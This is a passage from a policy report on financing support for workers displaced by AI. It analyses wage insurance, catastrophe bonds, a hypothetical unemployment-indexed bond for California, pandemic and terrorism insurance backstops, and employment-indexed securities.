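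Similarly, in Fofanah's simulation, changing how firms screened job applicants affected who got hired but not the total number of people displaced.

Wage insurance could create extra jobs by making people cheaper to hire. A worker who will accept $40,000 because the government adds $10,000 may get a job that an employer would not have offered at $50,000, or would have given to an AI system. Nobody has measured how many extra jobs this would create when many workers lose their jobs at once.

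Crowding out would also reduce the savings to the government. If an insured worker takes a job that somebody else would have had, she pays more tax and draws less in benefits, while the other person does the reverse. On the TAA figures, wage insurance would break even even if about 70% of the gain came from crowding out other workers. If most of the savings on unemployment benefits disappeared too, it could break even with only a little crowding out.

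Some evidence suggests that wage insurance can work in a weak labour market. The American study covered people who lost their jobs from 2009 to 2013, when unemployment was high, and Hyman and colleagues found no significant difference between counties with more and less unemployment. But a small group can do well in a bad labour market where 8 million people could not. Voyer warned that an earnings supplement has little chance of success where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Jobs may well be scarce when displacement comes. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession.

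Employers might also respond to a large programme by offering lower wages. In the small American programme, they did not know which applicants were eligible. If wage insurance were common, an employer who would have offered a worker $40,000 could offer $36,000. Her subsidy would rise from $10,000 to $12,000, so she and taxpayers would each bear $2,000 of the $4,000 cut. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, acknowledges this risk.

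Pay could fall even without such behaviour, because displaced workers tend to look for jobs similar to their old ones. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that AI affects clusters of occupations that use similar skills. A bookkeeper who loses her job may therefore find that payroll clerks and claims processors are losing theirs too. In a simulation where AI adoption reaches the scale of earlier automation by 2030 instead of gradually, workers in thinking-based occupations who have few other kinds of work to move into suffer immediate and severe pay losses. The study suggests wage insurance as one way to ease these losses.

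Wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no job. About 20% of the American workers just under 50 did not work at any point in the four years after their layoff, and eligibility for the insurance barely changed that share. In the scenario, the same share would be 1.6 million people.

If the other 6.4 million took $40,000 jobs and received half the gap for two years, wage insurance would cost $128 billion. If only 40% found work, as in the Canadian experiment's first 26 weeks, it would cost $64 billion. A government could afford either amount, but the cost falls as jobs become scarcer because the programme doesn't reach people who can't find work, who need help most. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, costs more as more people are out of work.

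Two years of payments may also cover little of the loss for workers who do find new jobs. If a 50-year-old earns $20,000 a year less until she retires at 65, she loses $300,000. Insurance that paid half the gap for two years would replace $20,000 of that, and the old American programme would have replaced $10,000.

### Plans for workers displaced by AI

Private insurers sell almost no wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues think adverse selection is one likely reason, as it is for job-loss policies. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would therefore almost certainly need public money.

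Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has supported wage insurance since the 1980s. Brookings (2016) presented a version of his plan that would supplement unemployment insurance and tie payments to the size of each worker's loss. He thought both parties might support it, since it would help the middle class and keep people in work. In late 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* gave new details and costs for a strategy to protect workers from disruption by AI.

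Third Way, a centre-left think tank, has proposed federal wage insurance as part of its wider *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026). The government would make temporary payments to workers over a certain age who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. One example in the plan is a 56-year-old who loses her job to automation and finds another at a much lower wage. The plan does not specify the minimum age, the share of the wage gap that the government would pay or the cost. Limiting payments to people displaced by AI would also raise the problem of proving what caused each layoff.

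Horwitz and Moller are more specific about funding. They would tax capital gains and dividends more like wages, with a separate tax-free allowance so that most households with small investments would owe little or nothing. They estimate that this would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains that built up before they inherited an asset. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, estimated that one way of doing this would raise more than $200 billion over ten years.

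Together, the two taxes would bring in about $60 billion a year. Paying 6.4 million workers in the scenario $10,000 each in wage insurance would cost $64 billion a year, leaving nothing for other parts of the plan, such as better unemployment insurance, apprenticeships and AI lessons in schools. Like Wyden's data-centre tax, these taxes could bring in more as AI replaces workers. But revenue could drop sharply if share prices fell, because people mostly pay tax on gains when they sell.

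Wage insurance might also reduce layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores part of the harm to other firms when the workers it displaces have less to spend. In the model, this harm shrinks as workers recover more of their old income, whether from new jobs or public payments. The worker who moves from $60,000 to $40,000 recovers two-thirds of her old pay from her new job alone and five-sixths with wage insurance. But wage insurance, like TAA's benefits, could instead increase layoffs by making firms more willing to dismiss people.

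## Catastrophe bonds

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance both rely on a government finding the money when many people claim at once. Property insurers help pay for their worst years by selling catastrophe bonds to investors, who earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a disaster happens. The market dates from the mid-1990s and mostly covers American storms and earthquakes. Investors who accept the risk of a hurricane might also accept the risk that millions of people lose their jobs, if the interest rate were high enough.

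### How the money moves

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $200 million of hurricane cover. It works through a special purpose insurer, a separate company that exists only to carry out the deal. Many of these companies are in Bermuda, where the Bermuda Monetary Authority (2026) registered 25 new ones in 2025. The company agrees to reinsure the Florida insurer and sells $200 million of bonds to investors. It holds their money as collateral in very safe assets, such as funds that hold US Treasury bills. The insurer pays the company a yearly premium, and the investors receive that premium plus the interest on the collateral.

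If no hurricane meets the bond's trigger during its term, usually three or four years, the investors get all their money back. If one does, the company sells collateral to pay the insurer, and the investors lose the amount paid.

Because the company is separate, the insurer's creditors can't take the collateral if the insurer fails. The insurer also doesn't have to trust a reinsurer's promise, since the investors handed over the full sum at the start. That would be an advantage in a mass displacement, when anyone who had promised to pay might be in trouble too. But the collateral has to be safe. Four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble after the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the value of their collateral.

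Governments also buy this cover. In May 2026 Jamaica bought $200 million of hurricane cover for four years (World Bank, *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, 2026). The World Bank issued the bond itself, rather than through a separate company, and signed a contract with Jamaica on matching terms.

### What sets off a payment

Most catastrophe bonds have an indemnity trigger, which pays according to the insurer's own losses above an agreed amount. Bonds with this trigger raised 81% of the catastrophe bond money in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The payment matches the loss closely, so there is little basis risk. But settling claims after a storm can take many months, and an insurer that knows investors will cover its losses has less reason to limit them. To encourage prevention, a $600 million bond that North Carolina's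 property insurance association sold in 2025 included incentives to reduce damage before a storm, according to GARP (2025).

A further 15% of the money came through industry loss triggers, which pay when the combined losses of all insurers pass a set level. A data firm estimates the total, so no single insurer can do much to inflate it. An insurer that covers many houses on the worst-hit stretch of coast may still lose far more than its share.

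Parametric triggers, which use a physical measurement, accounted for only 3%. Jamaica's bond divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. If a storm crosses a box with its central pressure below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives between 30% and 100% of the cover.

Catastrophe bonds can pay out very quickly. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, it took nine days to confirm that the country's previous bond would pay its full $150 million, and the money was due by 1 December, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*. But the same bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, because the air pressure had not fallen far enough to trigger a payout.

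### The price of a year's cover

Jamaica's 2026 bond pays investors a risk margin of 6.75% a year on top of the interest on their money. On $200 million, that is $13.5 million a year, which Jamaica has to fund through its premium.

Computer models of storms put the chance of at least a partial payout at 3.86% a year and the chance of a full one at 1.08%. Averaged over all the simulated years, including the many with no payout, investors lose 2.48% of their money a year. This is the expected loss, and it is worth about $5 million on this bond. The other $8.5 million is the extra return investors demand for taking the risk. The price of a catastrophe bond is usually quoted as a multiple:

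multiple = risk margin ÷ expected loss = 6.75% ÷ 2.48% = 2.7

So Jamaica pays $2.70 for every dollar it can expect to get back. That is a much better deal than IncomeAssure's customers got, since Hendren calculated that they paid over six times their expected claims. Jamaica also gets the money when it needs it most. Its credit rating was below investment grade even after an upgrade in December 2025, so borrowing heavily after a hurricane would be expensive.

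### A good run for investors

Jamaica paid $2.70, somewhat more than the average of $2.29 for bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026. Prices have been falling because investors have done well and want to buy more of the bonds. Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026) reports that its catastrophe bond index returned 11.4% in 2025. Regulated European funds that hold these bonds returned 7.87% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Evans's *UCITS cat bond fund returns hit 7.87% YTD after October* (2026).

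The market has also grown quickly, from $61.3 billion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025 to $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Sales reached a record $25.6 billion in 2025 and $22 billion so far in 2026.

Investors have also been lucky. *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026* (Willard, 2026) reports that the 2026 Atlantic hurricane season was the quietest since 1983. Insurers lost $42 billion to natural catastrophes in the first half of the year, down from $91 billion a year earlier, according to *Insured nat cat losses fall to $42bn in H1'26* (Mixides, 2026).

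Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022 and wiped out several bonds. Investors then demanded much more to hold similar ones, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The average multiple rose from 2.23 in the second quarter of 2021 to 4.82 two years later.

### Why money for disasters is scarce

A shortage of capital explains the jump better than a change in how investors saw the risk. Investors had just lost money, some had the rest tied up in disputed claims, and those who remained could demand much higher returns. Hurricane Ian may have made investors think hurricanes were somewhat more dangerous, but it is very unlikely to have made them think the models were wrong by a factor of two.

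Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, found the same pattern in the older reinsurance market. Insurers bought little cover for the largest disasters, though in theory that is the cover they should most want, and its price was high compared with expected losses. Of the eight explanations he considered, Froot thought the strongest were that capital was slow to enter the business and that reinsurers had the power to keep prices up. Catastrophe bonds have since brought in outside capital, which may be part of the reason multiples are now much lower than in 2023.

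Insurers could instead build up their own reserves in quiet years. Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell (1997), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risks*, explain why they don't. American accounting rules did not let insurers set money aside for a disaster that had not happened yet, so unspent premiums counted as profit and were taxed. An insurer with large cash reserves was also an attractive takeover target, and the buyer could spend the cash on something else. Jaffee and Russell concluded that the difficulty was holding enough money for long enough, and that catastrophes were not uninsurable by nature. An insurer saving for mass displacement would face the same difficulty, perhaps for decades.

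### A displacement bond on paper

The obvious candidate to receive the money from a bond that covers job losses is a state unemployment fund, because the state already has a system for paying laid-off workers. California's fund, for example, is almost empty and would owe about $19 billion in benefits in the illustrative scenario. Suppose it buys $1 billion of cover for four years. That is a large bond, but State Farm sold one for $1.5 billion in May 2026.

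The index is harder to choose. The unemployment rate falls when people stop looking for work. The monthly count of jobs on company payrolls avoids that problem, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it heavily. In September 2025 the bureau estimated that its count for March 2025 was 911,000 jobs too high. Employers' reports of AI layoffs would be even less reliable.

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job avoids most of these problems. It includes people who have given up looking for work, leaves out most students and pensioners, and is usually revised only slightly. It stood at 80.7% in November 2026. A bond could, for example, start paying when the three-month average is 3 percentage points below that level, and pay in full when it is 5 points below. The contract would use the figures as first published, so revisions could not undo a payment.

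If two-thirds of the scenario's 8 million workers were in this age group and none found new work, the share would fall by about 4 points, since there are roughly 130 million Americans of that age. The bond would pay California about $550 million, or 3% of the benefits the state owed. But if half of the 8 million found other jobs as the layoffs went on, the share would fall by only about 2 points and the bond would pay nothing, though California would still owe most of the $19 billion. The bond could also pay nothing if the layoffs fell mainly on California, because the index is national.

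A lower threshold would fix that, but the bond would then pay more often in ordinary recessions and cost more. Even at the current threshold, it would pay quite often. The share fell by about 5 points in the recession after 2007 and by more than 10 points in spring 2020, and a slower decline after 2000 came close to the threshold. Two full payouts in about 26 years suggest an expected loss of nearly 8% a year, though with so few events the true figure could easily be half or double that.

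Investors charge lower multiples for bonds that are more likely to pay out. In the second quarter of 2026, bonds with risk margins above 11% had an average multiple of just under 2. At that multiple, California would pay about 16% a year, or $160 million, for its $1 billion of cover. If it instead borrowed the $1 billion from the federal government after a disaster, it would repay about $118 million a year for ten years, and it would owe nothing if there was no disaster.

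A US state therefore has little use for a displacement bond. Jamaica has weak credit and can't be sure of borrowing cheaply after a hurricane, whereas a state can be sure of borrowing cheaply when it needs to. The bond would be more useful to a private insurer selling something like SingularityShield, which can't levy taxes or borrow from the federal government.

### How job losses differ from hurricanes

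The price of $160 million takes account only of past recessions. Modellers price a hurricane bond by simulating many thousands of possible storm seasons from records of past storms and of the buildings in their way. Such models can be wrong, but even the Los Angeles fires of 2025 were within the range that catastrophe models had produced, according to Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026). Modellers have no records of mass displacement by AI to work from, because it has never happened.

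Investors sometimes buy risks they don't understand well. Beazley, a London insurer, began selling large bonds against cyber attacks when no cyber attack had caused losses close to those of a major hurricane. According to Artemis, Beazley's 2024 bonds paid an average of 10.7 times their expected loss, and a similar bond in 2026 paid 6.8 times. The rating agency AM Best calls the extra return a novelty premium. If investors put the added risk from AI at 2% a year and charged the 2026 cyber multiple of 6.8 for it, California's price would rise from 16% to about 30%.

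If AI displaced workers slowly, a bond would be as hard to renew as an annual job-loss policy. Investors learn little about next year's hurricanes from this year's, so Jamaica could buy a larger bond within seven months of Melissa. But California's first bond might expire with the index down 2.5 points and pay nothing, and investors would then demand a ruinous price for the next one. A longer term would help, but few investors want to lock up money for ten years against a risk nobody can model. Slow official data also caused problems for the World Bank's pandemic bond.

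A catastrophe bond can cover losses that build up slowly. The payout on one issued in the first half of 2026 depends on a health insurer's medical benefit ratio, the share of premiums it spends on care, which takes a year to add up. The insurer's loss is limited to that year, but displaced workers may need help for several years, and a bond pays only once. Covering half of their pay for three years instead of one would raise the bill from $240 billion to $720 billion.

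Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors mainly because hurricanes have nothing to do with the stock market, which Swiss Re uses as a selling point. An investor who holds mostly shares can add some hurricane risk without making her worst years much worse. Job losses are different, because the index in California's bond fell furthest in 2008–2009 and in early 2020, when share prices also crashed. Investors would lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time, and would want a higher return for taking that risk.

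AI could reverse this if it made firms richer as it replaced their workers, because the bond would then lose money in the same years that shares rose. Investors who own a lot of technology shares might then accept a modest return on it. The bond could be written to pay out only if employment fell while company profits rose. That would make it cheaper, because it would not cover ordinary recessions. But firms may do most of their automating during recessions, and the bond would then pay nothing to the workers it was meant for.

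### The scenario against the market

Covering the whole $240 billion with catastrophe bonds would take about three and a half times the value of all such bonds now outstanding, and more than nine times the record amount sold in 2025.

The reinsurance industry is larger, with capital that reached $800 billion in 2026, including $144.5 billion from catastrophe bonds and similar sources, according to the broker Aon's figures in Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*. Another broker, Gallagher Re, uses a narrower definition and counted $648 billion at the end of 2025 (ProgramBusiness, 2026, *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*). The scenario would use up 30% of the $800 billion or 37% of the $648 billion.

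J. David Cummins, Neil Doherty and Anita Lo studied a loss of similar proportions in *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?* (2002). They estimated that if a $100 billion catastrophe hit American property insurers, who then had a little over $300 billion of capital, the industry could pay at least 93% of the claims, but a significant number of insurers would fail. One insurer's spare capital doesn't pay another's claims, so the industry's total capital overstates what it can pay. Reinsurers are stronger now. In *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, S&P Global Ratings expects 19 of the 20 it follows to keep their capital scores after a year of natural disasters so bad that it should come once in 250 years. But reinsurers hold that capital for hurricanes and earthquakes, which could still happen while millions of people were out of work.

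Investors as a whole could afford to put up the $240 billion needed in this scenario. The world's shares and bonds are worth more than $200 trillion, so it is about a tenth of 1% of the total. Whether investors would put it up depends on the price. At 16% a year, the cover would cost employers $38 billion annually, or about $250 for every job that unemployment insurance covers, starting in the first year. After a little more than six years without a payout, employers would have paid more than $240 billion in premiums.

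## Pandemic insurance and government backstops

COVID-19 is the closest recent example of a loss that struck nearly everyone at once, and private insurers paid for very little of it. Governments covered most of the cost through jobless benefits, wage subsidies and aid to businesses. The United States has a standing arrangement that splits terrorism losses between insurers and the government. Several countries considered something similar for pandemics, but the larger schemes never went ahead.

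### Why most business policies did not pay

Business-interruption insurance replaces the income a firm loses while it can't operate, for example after a fire. The research group CCMR (2021) quotes an estimate that between 30% and 40% of small American businesses carry it. When governments closed restaurants and shops in March 2020, many owners filed claims and most insurers refused to pay. The usual American policy pays only after "direct physical loss" of or damage to property, and more than 80% of policies also excluded viruses, as Campbell (2025) notes in *Companion Case Briefs*.

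Thousands of business owners sued their insurers over COVID-19 interruption losses. Insurers won over 95% of the 570 federal rulings on whether to dismiss a case, and over 76% of the 176 state rulings, according to JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*. Among state supreme courts, only Vermont's and North Carolina's sided with policyholders, according to McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024).

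In the North Carolina case, sixteen restaurants and bars argued that losing the use of their premises was a physical loss. Their policies did not define the phrase, and the court found both sides' readings reasonable, so it applied an old rule that ambiguous wording counts against the insurer. The same day, the court accepted the same argument from Cato, a clothing chain, but ruled against the chain because its policy excluded contamination by a virus. The restaurants' win will cost insurers little because the time limit for new claims in the state has passed, according to The National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025).

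British owners did better because some of their policies covered infectious disease or closure by the authorities. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, brought a test case on 21 types of policy, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court largely accepted its arguments for policyholders. Insurers later accepted about 43,000 claims and paid roughly £1.7 billion, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* data. The FCA had identified 370,000 policyholders the case might affect.

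Much of the British dispute was about what caused the losses. A pub that closed because of a local outbreak would have lost customers anyway, since the pandemic was everywhere, but the court ruled that insurers could not reduce a valid claim for that reason. An insurer covering AI job losses might similarly argue that a copywriter whose employer replaced her with AI would have lost her job anyway, because the firm's clients were using AI too.

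In April 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others (Appellants) v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe* (2026) that insurers could deduct government furlough payments from firms' claims, because the payments reduced the firms' losses. The payments covered most of the wages of staff sent home. Insurers had deducted about £1 billion on this basis, according to 3VB's *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* (2026).

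The same deduction could leave a worker with a policy that pays nothing in a crisis. Suppose she earned $60,000 and bought cover that tops up her state benefit to half her pay, which is $577 a week. If she receives an average benefit of $465, her insurer owes her $112 a week. If Congress adds $600 a week, as it did in 2020, she receives $1,065 from the government, and an insurer that can deduct the supplement owes her nothing.

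### Why insurers called the risk uninsurable

The pandemic cost an estimated $4.5 trillion in lost output in 2020, while insurers worldwide collect about $30 billion a year in business-interruption premiums, according to a report from the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance companies (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020, *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk*). Covering the loss would have taken 150 years of those premiums, or almost three years of the premiums for all property and casualty insurance, which total $1.6 trillion a year.

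In *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk*, Hartwig (2021) told the US Senate that American businesses may have lost as much as $1 trillion a month at the height of the pandemic, more than 200 times the monthly premiums for all commercial property insurance.

These comparisons make the risk look worse than it is. Insurers set those premiums to cover fires and storms, so the premiums are little guide to what insurers could collect for pandemic cover. Lost output is also a poor measure of firms' claims, as Schanz and colleagues acknowledge. Both sources have ties to the industry (Hartwig used to head an insurance trade association), though that does not make their conclusion wrong.

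Pandemic cover requires a lot of capital, which raises its price. Industry experts expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. If one comes every 35 years and every policy then pays in full, $100 of cover has an expected cost of $2.86 a year. The insurer also needs about $97 of capital, because all its other customers will be claiming that year too. If investors want 8% on that capital, the price rises to $10.63, nearly four times the expected cost. Schanz's *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk* uses numerical examples from Hartwig, Niehaus and Qiu (2020) to make the same point, that correlated losses require prohibitive amounts of capital.

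Correlation alone does not make a risk uninsurable, however. Life insurers generally cover pandemic deaths, although a pandemic raises death rates everywhere. A standard severe pandemic scenario has 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 people. In the United States, that means about 500,000 deaths and $15 billion of losses for life insurers, or 3% of their capital. In the illustrative scenario, the 8 million workers who lose their jobs are about 48 of every 1,000 employed, so claims per person covered would rise more than thirty times as much.

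Insurers also objected that governments decide how large the losses are. Schanz and colleagues argue that if private cover paid for lockdowns, officials could order them without bearing the full cost. This objection is weakened by research Hartwig cites, which found that visits to businesses fell by 60% early in the pandemic, mostly because customers chose to stay away. But insurers can't easily predict customers' fear either. With AI, governments would have less direct control over losses, though a government that subsidised AI adoption would add to insurers' claims.

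### The World Bank's pandemic bond

Investors had taken on a small amount of pandemic risk before COVID-19. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up a fund to send money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. In mid-2017 it sold $320 million of three-year bonds for the fund and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, which are contracts that also passed pandemic risk to investors. Donors, mainly Japan and Germany, paid the premiums.

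The bonds came in two classes. Class A raised $225 million and paid about 6.5 percentage points a year above the interbank interest rate. It mainly covered influenza, and its investors could lose at most a sixth of their money to a coronavirus. Class B raised $95 million and paid about 11.1 points above that rate, and its investors could lose everything to a coronavirus, Ebola or certain other diseases. The most the whole arrangement could pay for a coronavirus was about $196 million, less than half of its $425 million total.

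Investors lost money only if an outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks and caused at least 20 deaths in a second country. For a full coronavirus payment, the outbreak had to have caused at least 2,500 confirmed deaths and spread across several countries, and cases had to be growing in the poorer countries that the fund served.

The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The 12-week rule prevented any payment before late March. On 17 April, the firm that calculated the trigger confirmed that the outbreak had met all the conditions. The fund then divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. Class B investors lost all their money, and Class A investors lost a sixth of theirs.

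Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had already criticized the design in *Nature* in 2019, arguing that waiting for a disease to kill many people wasted the period when money could do most to stop it. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but investors paid nothing because it never caused 20 deaths in a second country. The rules also relied on confirmed cases and deaths, which countries with few laboratories undercount.

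The World Bank said the bond was meant for large outbreaks that crossed borders, and that a separate donor-funded pool of cash covered smaller ones. Congo did receive money from that pool. Investors also need conditions they can check, and a bond that paid after a few dozen deaths would have paid often and cost far more. The bond still proved a reasonable purchase, because the premiums came to a little over $100 million over three years, about half of what the countries received.

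The criticism that the World Bank's pandemic fund paid out too slowly still seems right, since a fund meant to stop outbreaks early should not have to wait 12 weeks. The same delay would matter less to laid-off workers who were receiving unemployment benefits. The size of the payout would matter more, because $196 million would replace half the pay of only about 6,500 workers for a year. The World Bank dropped plans for a second bond in 2020.

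### How the terrorism backstop divides a loss

After insurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government promises to pay part of the claims if the Treasury secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism and total insured losses exceed $200 million.

Under the 2019 renewal of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before in the lines of business the law covers. The government pays 80% of losses above that, and the insurer pays 20%. Once the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither has to pay any more.

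The Treasury can recover its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. If insurers have paid less than a set industry-wide amount, roughly the sum of their deductibles, the Treasury must collect 140% of the shortfall, up to a limit based on what it spent. Recovery beyond that amount is optional. No Treasury secretary has ever certified an attack, so nobody has tested these terms with a real claim.

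The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an industry coalition's warning that the programme works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for correlated AI liability losses, in which companies and then their whole industry would pay before the government did.

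That proposal borrows from the US scheme for nuclear accidents. The original 1957 scheme required operators to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million at the time, and the government covered up to $500 million beyond that, according to *Insuring the Uninsurable* (2022). Congress later added a middle layer that makes every reactor operator contribute after a serious accident at any one plant. The equivalent for job losses would be a charge on employers or AI companies after the layoffs, similar to the way employers already repay states' unemployment debts.

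### Proposals for the next pandemic

The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (PRIA), first introduced in Congress in 2020, followed the terrorism insurance law but had more generous terms. A declared public health emergency would have triggered coverage. Participating insurers would have paid losses up to 5% of their premiums, and the government would have paid 95% of losses above that, leaving insurers the other 5%. The bill capped covered losses at $750 billion. Hartwig estimated that insurers' combined share could not exceed about $50 billion a year.

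Congress never passed the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (PRIA). Insurers preferred a rival plan in which businesses would buy cover directly from the government and insurers would handle only the paperwork. That plan would have used a formula to replace up to 80% of a firm's revenue for three months, so firms that lost nothing would also have received money. PRIA would have avoided this by assessing each claim, but Hartwig warned that insurers could not have processed millions of claims at once.

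The UK already had a model in Pool Re, created in 1993 after reinsurers withdrew in response to IRA bombings in London. Insurers pay premiums into a shared fund, and the Treasury promises to lend if the fund runs out. Unlike TRIA, Pool Re builds up money before an attack. Industry figures proposed a pandemic version in 2020, but ministers did not adopt it. They agreed instead to reinsure cover for live events against government-ordered cancellation, in a scheme worth up to £800 million. It opened in September 2021, after England had lifted most of its restrictions, and sold little cover.

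France adds a compulsory charge to property insurance to pay for natural disasters, and a state-backed company called CCR reinsures the insurers. In 2020 French insurers suggested extending the idea to closures ordered by the government. Small firms would receive lump sums, and insurers would cover a limited share of the losses, with the state covering the rest. Businesses objected to paying a new compulsory premium, and the government dropped the plan at the end of the year.

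Hartwig came to doubt that the United States needed such a scheme, because Congress had approved $5.7 trillion of pandemic relief within a year without one and could adjust each package as it went. Schanz, by contrast, thinks aid arranged after the event does little to match money to need or to encourage firms to prepare. The case for arranging help in advance is stronger for job losses from AI than for pandemics, since Congress may be slow to react when the losses are gradual.

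### A backstop for job-loss policies

Suppose all of the roughly 166 million employed Americans held a private policy that replaced half their pay for a year. At the bare premium of $930, insurers would collect about $154 billion a year, all of which would go to claims from ordinary job losses. The illustrative scenario would add $120 billion of claims in each of two years. If a backstop applied only to those extra claims, the two sets of terms would divide them each year as follows.

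| Who bears the extra cost | On the terrorism act's terms | On the proposed pandemic act's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $45 billion | $13 billion |
| Federal government | $55 billion | $107 billion |
| Workers, through unpaid claims | $20 billion | $0 |

Under the terms of the terrorism backstop, insurers could bear their layer of the losses. Hartwig's figures imply that American property and casualty insurers had roughly $900 billion of capital in 2021, so their $45 billion layer would use about 5% of that capital each year. The federal layer would cost less than half of what Washington spent on emergency unemployment benefits in fiscal 2020 alone. The cap would hurt displaced workers by cutting their payments by a sixth in the years when they most needed the money.

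Recovering the federal share would be harder than it is for terrorism. A business usually can't drop its property insurance to avoid a surcharge, because its lender requires the cover, but a worker could cancel a job-loss policy immediately. The Treasury would need to collect the money from payrolls or profits instead. Recovering the $111 billion it would spend over the two years would take about $70 a year from each remaining worker for ten years, before interest.

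A backstop would also not reduce adverse selection, which Hendren found to be a much larger obstacle to private job-loss cover than correlated losses. The terrorism law could bring back a market that had worked before 2001, but there has never been a working private market for job-loss insurance. A government that wanted one would have to subsidise premiums in ordinary years as well, as Sweden does.

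### Keeping insurers from passing on the bad risks

Insurers with a government backstop have a reason to keep low-risk customers and pass high-risk ones to the state. In job-loss cover, an insurer might keep nurses and roofers and pass on bookkeepers and call-centre staff. It could also make less effort to limit the size of claims once the government was paying most of them.

The terrorism law deals with this partly by making insurers pay a deductible and then 20 cents of each further dollar of claims. Under the pandemic bill, they would have paid 5 cents after the deductible, which would have given them much less reason to check claims or charge risky firms more.

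TRIA also requires insurers to offer cover, so they can't refuse customers in dangerous places. But it doesn't fix the price, so an insurer could still charge more than anyone would want to pay. A similar rule for job-loss policies would therefore have to limit how much more an insurer could charge a bookkeeper than a nurse, and nurses might then decline to buy.

France uses another method to reinsure natural disasters. An insurer that buys proportional cover from CCR, the French reinsurer, passes on the same share of every policy, usually half, along with the same share of the premiums. It therefore can't pass on only the houses on flood plains. Under the same terms, an insurer covering job losses would keep half the risk on high-risk workers such as bookkeepers and give up half the premiums from lower-risk workers such as nurses. The reinsurer would still have to set the right price, because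 charging too little would attract insurers with mostly risky customers.

### Why people don't buy cover when they expect help

Even if insurers offer the cover, few firms may want it. Schanz and colleagues note that few businesses bought PathogenRX, a pandemic insurance product that went on sale before COVID-19. Some firms probably underestimated the risk. Others may have expected the government to rescue them, which makes it sensible not to buy insurance. Hartwig thought that many firms, perhaps most, would also go without cover under the American proposals unless the government heavily subsidised the price.

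Workers have at least as much reason to wait for government help. Congress added to unemployment benefits in 2020, and it may do so again if millions of people lose their jobs together. That aid would make a policy that pays only in a mass displacement less valuable when it pays out, especially if the insurer can deduct the aid from the payout. Uninsured workers would also get the aid, so those who paid premiums may feel that they wasted their money.

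A government could try to get people to buy cover by promising not to help the uninsured, but few voters or workers would believe it, because no elected government is likely to leave millions of unemployed people without money. Schanz suggests that compulsory cover may be the best choice for pandemics, where the state has to guarantee everything anyway. Compulsory job-loss cover with a state guarantee would stop people from opting out, but it would be very close to unemployment insurance with private companies handling the claims.

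## Securities indexed to wages or employment

A displacement-indexed security is a tradable asset whose payment depends on a published measure of employment, wages or labour force participation. The catastrophe bond sketched for California would be one. Investors would take on the risk more readily if AI raised profits in the same years that it eliminated jobs. People who own many shares could then promise part of their gains to workers who lose their jobs, and workers could pay a small sum for that promise. Economists have proposed several ways to arrange this trade, and exchanges have tried simpler contracts, most of which had few buyers.

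### Markets in national income

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, has argued since the early 1990s that people can't trade the asset that matters most to them. Shiller, in *Institutions for Managing Risks to Living Standards*, estimated that future earnings made up 73.7% of American wealth in 1996. Financial assets, the only part with large, liquid markets, made up 16.2%. (The split is rough, because nobody has ever traded a claim on national income and he had to infer its price.)

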